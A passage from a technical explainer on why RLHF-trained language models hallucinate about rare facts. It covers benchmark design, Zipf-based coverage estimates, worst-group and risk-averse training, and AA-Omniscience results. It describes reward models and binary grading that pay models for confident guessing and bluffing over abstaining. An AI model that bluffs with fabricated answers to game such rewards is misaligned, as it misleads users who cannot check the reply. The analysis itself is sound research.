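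Both remedies reduced the error, but all the models remained badly overconfident. Neither remedy requires anyone to check more facts, which saves work but limits their value for rare questions, because they use human preference, or the reward model's prediction of it, as a substitute for correctness. If raters preferred the false claim about the landlord because it was better written, retraining would teach the reward model to reward high confidence in that claim.

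### Testing reward models on factual questions

More recent benchmarks directly test whether reward models can recognise accurate answers. In the factuality section of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model has to pick the accurate answer out of four. Some of the wrong answers contain errors that a language model made unprompted, and others contain subtle errors that it was told to make. Reward models had more trouble spotting the unprompted errors, which is discouraging for RLHF because the errors they have to catch in training are also unprompted. The final set has 213 items with unprompted errors and 269 with instructed ones, so an average score probably overstates how well a reward model would do in training.

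The test's labels come from language models too. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the developers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. This filter should remove many labeling mistakes, but it probably also removes many questions about obscure facts, where the two models are more likely to disagree. If both models make the same mistake, the item stays in the test with the wrong label.

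Some wrong labels remained. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistical patterns in models' results to flag 20 suspicious items in the factuality section, and found that about half were mislabelled. In some of these, the supposedly accurate answer contained fabrications. The audit picked out the most suspicious items, so the error rate for the whole section could be much lower.

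AI judges can also mistake correct answers for hallucinations. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that they often did this with answers human annotators had marked factually correct, mainly because their instructions asked about faithfulness instead of factual correctness. Changing that criterion brought their labels closer to the human ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a similar problem in rewards designed for factuality, several of which gave credit for length, format or brevity instead.

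## How an average improves while rare queries do not

A developer could train a model on rewards that favour bluffing about obscure subjects and still report a large fall in hallucination. Most questions are about well-documented subjects, so they dominate the average.

The average error rate is a weighted sum over groups of queries:

$$E = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of all queries in group $g$, and $e_g$ is the error rate within that group. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 95% of queries are common and 5% are rare, and that a model errs on 20% of the common ones and 60% of the rare ones. The average error rate is $0.95 \times 20\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 22\%$. Training then cuts the error rate on common queries to 8%.

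| | Errors on common queries | Errors on rare queries | Average error rate | Rare queries' share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 22% | 14% |
| After, rare queries no better | 8% | 60% | 10.6% | 28% |
| After, rare queries worse | 8% | 70% | 11.1% | 32% |

The average roughly halves in both of the last two rows, even though the model in the third row has become less reliable on rare queries. The two averages differ by only half a point, and a test of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about one point at that level, so it couldn't tell them apart. Reporting rare questions separately would help, but a test with the same mix would contain only about 50 of them, and their error rate would be uncertain by about 7 points.

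The same arithmetic affects what developers choose to work on. Eliminating every error on rare queries would lower the original average by 3 points. Cutting errors on common queries from 20% to about 17% would lower it by the same amount and is probably much easier.

### Training gives topics the same kind of weight

The RLHF objective is also an average, taken over the prompts in the feedback data. Grouping those prompts by topic gives

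$$J(\theta) = \sum_k q_k\, J_k(\theta), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \sum_k q_k\, \nabla J_k(\theta)$$

where $q_k$ is topic $k$'s share of the feedback prompts and $J_k$ is the average reward on that topic, minus the penalty for drift. The second equation gives the direction in which training moves the model's parameters $\theta$. A topic's influence on that direction is proportional to its share of the prompts, multiplied by how strongly its own reward responds to a change in the parameters. One prompt among 50,000 has a weight of 0.002%, however much the answer matters to the person asking.

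Reward models learn from an average over comparisons, with similar results. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and trained a single reward model on their combined choices. They varied how many raters came from each group. The last column below is an average calculated from their figures, with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

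| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy on the minority's choices fell by 28 points between the first row and the last, ending worse than a coin toss, while the weighted average rose slightly. The comparison with rare facts is imperfect because the minority in this experiment wanted something different and was outvoted by the majority, whereas a rare topic can suffer simply from having too few examples in the data.

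### A million topics and 50,000 prompts

If topics follow Zipf's law, we can roughly estimate how much of what people ask a feedback set could cover. Under this law, the topic ranked $k$ in popularity receives a share of queries proportional to $1/k^s$. With an exponent $s$ of 1, the 100th most popular topic gets a hundredth as many queries as the first.

Assume a million topics, an exponent of 1, and 50,000 feedback prompts drawn at random from users' queries. The sum of $1/k$ over a million topics is about 14.4, so the expected number of prompts on topic $k$ is

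$$\frac{50{,}000}{14.4\,k} \approx \frac{3{,}500}{k}$$

Each topic ranked below about 3,500th gets less than one prompt on average. There are more than 996,000 of these topics, and together they receive about 39% of all queries. Doubling the number of prompts would lower that share by less than 5 percentage points.

Some of those topics would get a prompt by luck, and a few of the more popular topics would get none. Allowing for chance, about 35% of queries would concern topics with no prompt. A developer could check this without assuming Zipf's law by using the Good–Turing method, which Kalai and Vempala applied to pretraining text. This method estimates the share of new queries on uncovered topics from the share of feedback prompts that are the only one on their topic.

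The result depends heavily on the assumed exponent. Lillo and Ruggieri (2021), in *Estimating the Total Volume of Queries to a Search Engine*, fitted Zipf's law to searches for recipes in Italian during 2017. They got an exponent of 0.77 from Google Trends data and 0.55 from another tool, SearchVolume. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives about 1.2 for questions about code and documentation.

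| Exponent | Rank beyond which a topic expects less than one prompt | Share of queries beyond that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.77 | about 3,200 | 76% |
| 1 | about 3,500 | 39% |
| 1.2 | about 2,100 | 15% |

The published exponents don't establish how steep the distribution of topics is. Lillo and Ruggieri counted differently worded searches for the same dish as separate queries, so the distribution of topics could be steeper than theirs. The exponent of 1.2 deserves little weight because the same source reports that the top 10% of queries make up 45% of traffic, and in any large set of queries an exponent of 1.2 would imply a far larger share. The number of topics is arbitrary, since "biography" could be counted as one topic or a million.

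### What people ask chatbots about

Data on real conversations looks very different depending on how finely researchers divide it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up about 77%. Categories this broad cover nearly everything, but a single category for specific information would include questions about both Einstein's birthday and the schoolteacher's.

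Finer divisions show a much longer tail. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the model-comparison website, sorted prompts into 600 clusters. The largest held 1% of the prompts, and the shares of the others quickly fell below 0.5%. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) found only 29 clusters, and the ten largest held 78% of the clustered prompts, but about 24,000 prompts didn't fit into any cluster. Both results are compatible with a Zipf distribution, but neither can confirm its exponent. A cluster in the *Chatbot Arena* analysis needed at least 32 prompts, so a question that only one person had asked couldn't form its own cluster.

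A broad subject can be covered even if it makes up a small share of prompts. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) divides conversations into 36 subtopics, with politics accounting for 0.3% of conversations and news for 0.2%. A random sample of 50,000 prompts with those shares would include about 150 on politics and 100 on news. The 150 political prompts may be enough to teach a model how to answer political questions, but they would cover hardly any individual facts about minor politicians.

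The coverage example also assumes that feedback prompts come from the same mix of queries that users send, which often isn't true. Programming makes up about 30% of the prompts in LMArena's preference data, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), compared with 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied. Some of that gap may exist because programmers use ChatGPT's models through other tools. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found differences between platforms within a single study. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 3.5% of conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 21.6% in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A developer who trained on one platform's prompts and deployed the model on the other would give some topics several times too much weight and others far too little.

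### Where no prompt falls

If no feedback prompt concerns a topic, its $q_k$ is zero and it drops out of the training objective. A model with separate parameters for each topic would then answer questions on that topic exactly as it did before RLHF. Real language models share parameters across topics, so training on one topic changes the answers on others. Answers on an uncovered topic therefore depend on the starting model and on how the training generalizes.

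Training can make a model better or worse at recalling types of fact that the training didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues' models got better, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' model got worse as it learned new facts. Feedback can also change a model's default answer to unfamiliar questions. The 39% in the coverage example is therefore an estimate of how many queries depend on generalization. Some of those queries will improve, though more likely in how the model answers than in which facts it knows.

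### Training for the worst group

A developer who cares about rare queries can change the objective so that common ones no longer dominate. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

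where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on one example. The same model results from minimising the average loss under the least favourable mixture of the groups, because the least favourable mixture consists entirely of the worst group.

They tested it on three classification tasks. In one, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. The other tasks were recognising hair colour in photographs of faces and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The table gives test accuracy, first averaged over all examples and then for the worst group.

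| Training | Birds, average | Birds, worst | Faces, average | Faces, worst | Sentences, average | Sentences, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, run to convergence | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

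Group DRO greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, while lowering average accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but only when training stopped early or included a strong penalty on large parameters. The bird photographs were a partial exception. Models trained to convergence fitted nearly every training example in every group, so the method had almost no errors left to prioritise, and the small groups still did badly on new examples. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group of birds was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

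This is a serious obstacle for rare facts. The model could learn what a waterbird looks like from the thousands of other images and apply that to the 56 unusual ones. But private individuals' birthdays follow no pattern, so a model could memorise every one in the training group, reach a loss of zero, and be no better at predicting a birthday it hasn't seen. Worst-group training could still teach it to abstain if a wrong date incurs a higher loss than abstaining.

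### Worst-group versions of preference learning

Two methods from 2024 apply the idea to human preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group of raters $u$ and train the language model on the least satisfied group:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

On 50 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers of Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, before and after training. With a single reward model and ten majority raters for every minority rater, the trained model won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. Max-min training, which used equal groups of raters, raised those figures to 57.5% and 60.0%. A single reward model trained on equal groups reached 56.0% and 52.0%, so more balanced data probably accounts for part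 of the gain.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, make the corresponding change to DPO:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss. Training gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high, and an adjustment for group size keeps small groups from getting too little weight. The researchers tested a close variant with Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The variant raised accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gaps between countries.

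In the simulations, giving small groups more weight helped when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but some were harder to learn, this weighting did nothing, while the worst-group method still helped. This matters for rare queries because they are harder to answer as well as less common.

Neither experiment tested factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that groups could also be topics, such as physics and chemistry, or truthful and unanswerable cases, but they don't test this in their main experiments.

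### The groups have to exist before training

Sagawa and colleagues' method requires a group label on every training example, and Ramesh and colleagues' method requires one on every comparison. To apply either method to factual questions, someone would first have to decide which questions are rare. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts or Mallen and colleagues' page views could provide a rough label.

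The choice of groups also matters because each group's error rate is itself an average. If a developer treats all legal questions as one group, accurate answers about famous rulings can hide failures on little-cited ones. Giving every topic its own group doesn't solve this, because most of the million topics in the coverage example have no prompts and therefore no training loss to measure.

Chakraborty and colleagues' method can find groups without labels, but a developer has to set the number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. After four rounds it had placed every simulated rater correctly. But it sorts people by what they prefer, so if all raters reward confident answers about obscure rulings, their choices don't show that those rulings need a separate group.

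### A group also needs a reliable reward

Suppose that raters can't look up the appeal rulings and choose between "landlord" and "tenant" at random. No model can predict new random choices better than a coin toss, so the loss stays high however long training continues. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group has very noisy labels, group DRO either overfits the noise or leaves the groups with unequal losses. Under Ramesh and colleagues' weighting, the rulings would keep gaining influence without teaching the model anything about law. If raters instead lean towards confident answers, the loss can fall, but the extra weight then trains the model more strongly to answer confidently about obscure rulings.

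Training can fail to improve a group even when the labels are accurate. In the opening example, the worst-group error rate is 60% both before and after the gain on common queries. A pure worst-group objective therefore doesn't change when errors on common queries fall from 20% to 8%, and wouldn't change if they went back up. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They describe a version that balances the worst group against the average, but how to set that balance is an open question.

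### Risk-averse training

Another approach avoids named groups by concentrating on whatever earns the lowest reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual measure, conditional value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

$Z$ is the reward, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$ is the level that marks off the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of rewards. With $\alpha = 0.2$, training maximises the average reward of the worst-scoring fifth of answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this kind of method to two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and gradually narrowed training to the prompts with the worst results. It reports less negative and toxic text on difficult prompts, and better performance than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. Those tasks don't test whether answers are true.

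The earlier bluffing example shows how risk aversion might help with facts. When raters caught 20% of fabrications, bluffing earned an average of 0.64, compared with 0.3 for abstaining. But 18% of the bluffs earned −1 instead of 1. The worst fifth therefore averaged −0.8, so a risk-averse learner would abstain.

That result depends on detected fabrications scoring −1 during training. A reward model that can't distinguish the fabrications a rater would catch from the rest may score all of them near the average of 0.64. Answers that say "I don't know" would then score lowest, and risk-averse training would put the most weight on replacing them.

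## Error rates by rarity and by field

PopQA and *Head-to-Tail* sort short questions by how popular their subjects are. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in longer answers and in questions about court cases. They tested finished chat models, which are closer to what the public uses than the base models in most pretraining studies.

### Biographies, user queries and court cases

*FActScore* (2023) introduced the scoring method used in the biography tests described earlier. Min, Krishna and colleagues asked ChatGPT and other systems for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and human annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, 58% of ChatGPT's claims were correct, but the share fell from about 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. At those rates, a biography with 30 claims would have about 6 false ones for a famous person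 and about 25 for an obscure one.

Everyone in that test had a Wikipedia page, which the schoolteacher does not. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) covered less documented subjects, using 7,919 names of people, places, products and other things taken from real conversations between users and chatbots. About half of the names had no Wikipedia page, so a test based on an encyclopedia would miss many of the subjects people ask about. The researchers had 15 language models write about each name and checked the results against material from the web. The models consistently hallucinated more on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

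The main early study in law, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), asked four models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, the lowest level of the federal system. They also did better on cases that other courts cite more often. A lawyer who tested a chatbot only on famous Supreme Court rulings would therefore overestimate its accuracy on little-cited appeals.

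These results, for models released by 2024, show a large gap in error rates between common and rare subjects after post-training. The base models also had a gap, so RLHF may not have caused it.

### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They classed answers to five kinds of task as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals and replies that miss the question. The tasks included addition and questions about nearby cities, for which they measured difficulty by how obscure the city was.

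The newer models, which were larger and had more instruction training, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave wrong answers instead. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which the models were fully reliable. Human checkers often accepted wrong answers, which fits the results on raters described earlier.

OpenAI reported a similar pattern for its reasoning models in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). PersonQA, its internal test, contains questions on publicly known facts about people.

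| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate, as OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. If OpenAI's hallucination rate is a share of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. The hallucination rates as AA-Omniscience defines them would then be about 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o3 on both of OpenAI's measures, which OpenAI attributed partly to smaller models knowing less about the world.

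PersonQA no longer has its own heading in OpenAI's recent documentation. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the only subsection under hallucinations covers performance in cases that users flagged. These cases have the advantage over a fixed set of questions that they come from real use, but users can only flag errors they notice. Someone who asks for the schoolteacher's birthday and gets a wrong date has no reason to report it, so flagged cases probably include too few errors about rare facts.

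### How AA-Omniscience separates knowledge from guessing

AA-Omniscience provides more recent results, split by field. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources that Jackson and colleagues call authoritative.

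The overall score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. At the launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that all but three models scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The score is accuracy minus the error rate, in percentage points, so any two of the published figures are enough to work out the rest. For example, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57%, and a score of 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 43% it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of 86%.

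The table shows the same calculation for five models on the original 6,000 questions. Some figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded. The "neither" column combines abstentions and partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
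| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |

GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it also gave more wrong answers because it attempted nearly everything. Gemini 3 Pro behaves similarly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its accuracy was 14 points above the previous record, but its hallucination rate was the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was no more likely to decline a question when it lacked the answer.

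The hallucination rate rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 73% for Claude Fable 5.1, but the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 24%. The newer model makes fewer errors because it can answer more questions correctly, though it is more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. For most users, the hallucination rate alone is therefore a misleading way to compare the two models.

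The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and set a new record for accuracy. Its accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but additional wrong answers roughly offset that gain, so its overall score stayed level. The Claude Opus line moved in the same direction. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

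A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its maximum reasoning effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. This is one of the largest improvements between successive models on the benchmark, although it is unclear from the figures which change in training produced it.

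A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In the same month, the lowest rate that Jackson and colleagues listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. It almost never gave a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer correctly, which a model can achieve by declining nearly everything. Such a model is unlikely to invent facts about the schoolteacher, but it may be of little use on other subjects too.

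### What version 1.1 changed

By autumn 2026, many of the original questions had become easy for the leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 with 3,000 questions, covering the same number of topics as the first version. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 that it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or wrong.

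Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions changed. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 67% to 68%, but this is not an improvement in the model, since the same model was tested on both versions.

Artificial Analysis has again published some of the questions and kept the others private. Across 86 models at launch, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, which suggests that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole. Developers could still train on the public questions later, but the launch scores provide a baseline for detecting this, since a model trained on those questions should score unusually well on the public set.

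At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the results for two of the three:

| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
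| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

Carbon's share of correct answers was about 9 points lower than Fable 5.1's, but it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 93% of Carbon's were right, compared with about 76% of Fable 5.1's. Someone with a specialist question would have good reason to prefer Carbon if they can't check the reply, but might prefer Fable 5.1 if they can, because it finds the right answer more often.

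The gap between these two models is much larger than the sampling error, which is between 1 and 1.5 points for each net score with 3,000 questions. But on the original version in September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by only 44 to 43, which is too close to show that one was better.

### The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Carbon than 11% and attributes it to an Artificial Analysis update of 7 November. The listing from the start of that month doesn't support that figure. Its lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google released just before Carbon.

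The discrepancy may come from a mix-up between the two models. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Argon could meet that condition. It was outside the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, and with a 4% hallucination rate its accuracy could be as high as 48%. Alternatively, Artificial Analysis may have revised Carbon's result during the week. Until its own listing gives 4.2% for Carbon, 11% is the better-supported figure.

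Voss also writes that Carbon hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions", which makes the figure sound like an error rate over all questions. Carbon's error rate happens to be between 4% and 5%, so this reading is nearly right for Carbon. But anyone who read Fable 5.1's 69% the same way would think it gave about three times as many wrong answers as it did.

Google's own tests rank the two Gemini models in the opposite order. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that, according to Google, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's. Both results could be true, because Google mentions Carbon retrieving relevant sources and pointing out discrepancies, while AA-Omniscience allows no search or other tools. A model can avoid closed-domain hallucinations and still guess when it has no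 document. Google's tests are internal, so outsiders can't check how it counted unsupported claims.

### Differences between fields

No model led in every field at the 2025 launch. By overall score, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A general ranking was therefore a poor guide for a hospital or a law firm, and probably still is, although these results are now out of date.

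In its charts for each field, Artificial Analysis colours each model's score relative to the other models' scores in that field, from red for the lowest to green for the highest. A model can be green in law and yellow in health and still give a larger share of wrong answers in law, if the legal questions are harder for all the models. The colours help with choosing a model for legal work, but they don't show whether models are more likely to get legal questions wrong than health questions.

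Scores on narrower topics are also imprecise, so a developer could easily mistake luck for specialist knowledge. Version 1.1 has an average of about 71 questions per topic, which gives a model with 50% accuracy a sampling error of about 6 points. The hallucination rate is even less certain because it uses only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. At Fable 5.1's overall accuracy, that leaves about 23 questions per topic and a sampling error of roughly 10 points.

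The average for a specialist field can also mix well-known and rare facts, as when law combines landmark rulings with little-cited appeals. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish results by how often each fact appears in pretraining text, and it couldn't for most commercial models, whose pretraining text is private. Every question also comes from a source that the benchmark's developers considered authoritative, so a fact recorded only in a local newspaper is unlikely to appear. The accuracy scores may therefore be too optimistic for questions like the schoolteacher's birthday.

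### Rare topics and rare failures

Models also fail occasionally on questions that almost anyone could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 such prompts. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions, and the researchers ran them repeatedly to see whether a model succeeded every time.

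The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, and given several attempts, they could solve every family of related versions. But their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the versions in a family. The weakest of the 18 models scored about 80 points lower when it had to succeed consistently than when it was given several attempts.

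If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. A company that runs the same simple task thousands of times a day would notice the errors, but a test with one attempt per question would make the model look nearly perfect.

These failures have little to do with rare facts. The researchers chose tasks that need no specialist knowledge, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The model usually has the necessary ability but sometimes fails to use it. Taking the most common of several answers would often fix this kind of error, but it can't recover a birthday that the model never learned. Asking several times could still reveal that the model doesn't know the answer, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person.

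AA-Omniscience gives models one attempt at each question, so its results can't distinguish a model that never gets a fact right from one that happened to miss it on that attempt. Repeating the questions would help, especially for facts that models have stored but recall unreliably.

The failure rates in *Humanity's First Exam* don't apply to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes the test good at exposing unreliable behaviour, but it also makes the prompts harder for models than a random sample of easy questions.

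### Why these scores can't isolate the effect of RLHF

Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training, because the models can differ in size, pretraining text, SFT examples, preference data, factuality rewards and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. The scores alone therefore don't justify crediting feedback training for the fall from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, or blaming it for o3's errors on PersonQA. Developers seldom publish scores from just before and just after RLHF, so outsiders see only the combined result of these differences.

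Size alone could explain much of the difference in accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggested that Grok 4's lead in 2025 might come from its scale, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. They also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not always more reliable. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better overall score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. This fits the idea that pretraining mostly determines which facts a model can recall, while later training has more influence on when it declines to answer. But these models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

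Some entries cover more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so the result is for a product that can use either.

A better experiment would start with one base model and save a copy after SFT and another after RLHF. Researchers would ask both copies the same questions several times and record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They would compare the results for facts that appear once, ten times and thousands of times in the pretraining text. If RLHF reduced errors on the rarest facts, the breakdown would show whether the model had recalled more of them or had declined to answer more often.

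Existing experiments cover parts of this design:

- Zhou and colleagues included Llama 2 in base and chat versions of the same size, and looked at results by difficulty. The chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't separate them.
- Lin, Gao and colleagues measured Llama 2 after each stage of their own training, but they used AI feedback and mainly reported averages over all the biographies.
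- Yang and colleagues tested models before and after RL on questions of very different obscurity, but they rewarded correct answers and not human preferences.

Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing how the effect of training changes with rarity. Training produced large gains on common questions and none on the hardest ones. RLHF gives a weaker signal about obscure facts than rewards based on checked answers, so it probably doesn't teach models more of those facts. But it could well have a different effect on how often they abstain.

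Open models make the full experiment possible. OLMo 2's developers have released its pretraining text and copies of the model from several stages of post-training. Those stages use DPO and RL with checkable answers, so a team studying RLHF itself would have to add a reward model and human comparisons.

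## Rewards that pay for saying "I don't know"

A rater who can't look up an appeal ruling may reward a bluff by mistake. Checking against an answer key prevents this because it catches every false answer. But even with perfect checking, training can teach a model to bluff if a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models have this flaw. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so a random guess at the schoolteacher's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The result also covers models that can search, because guessing still scores higher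 on average than abstaining when a search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who choose between training runs by benchmark score will therefore tend to pick the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues expect new hallucination tests to change little while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

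This is an argument about incentives, and the 2025 paper has no training experiment to test it. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), lists RLHF among the effective mitigations but says that hallucination persists even in state-of-the-art models.

### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then

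$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

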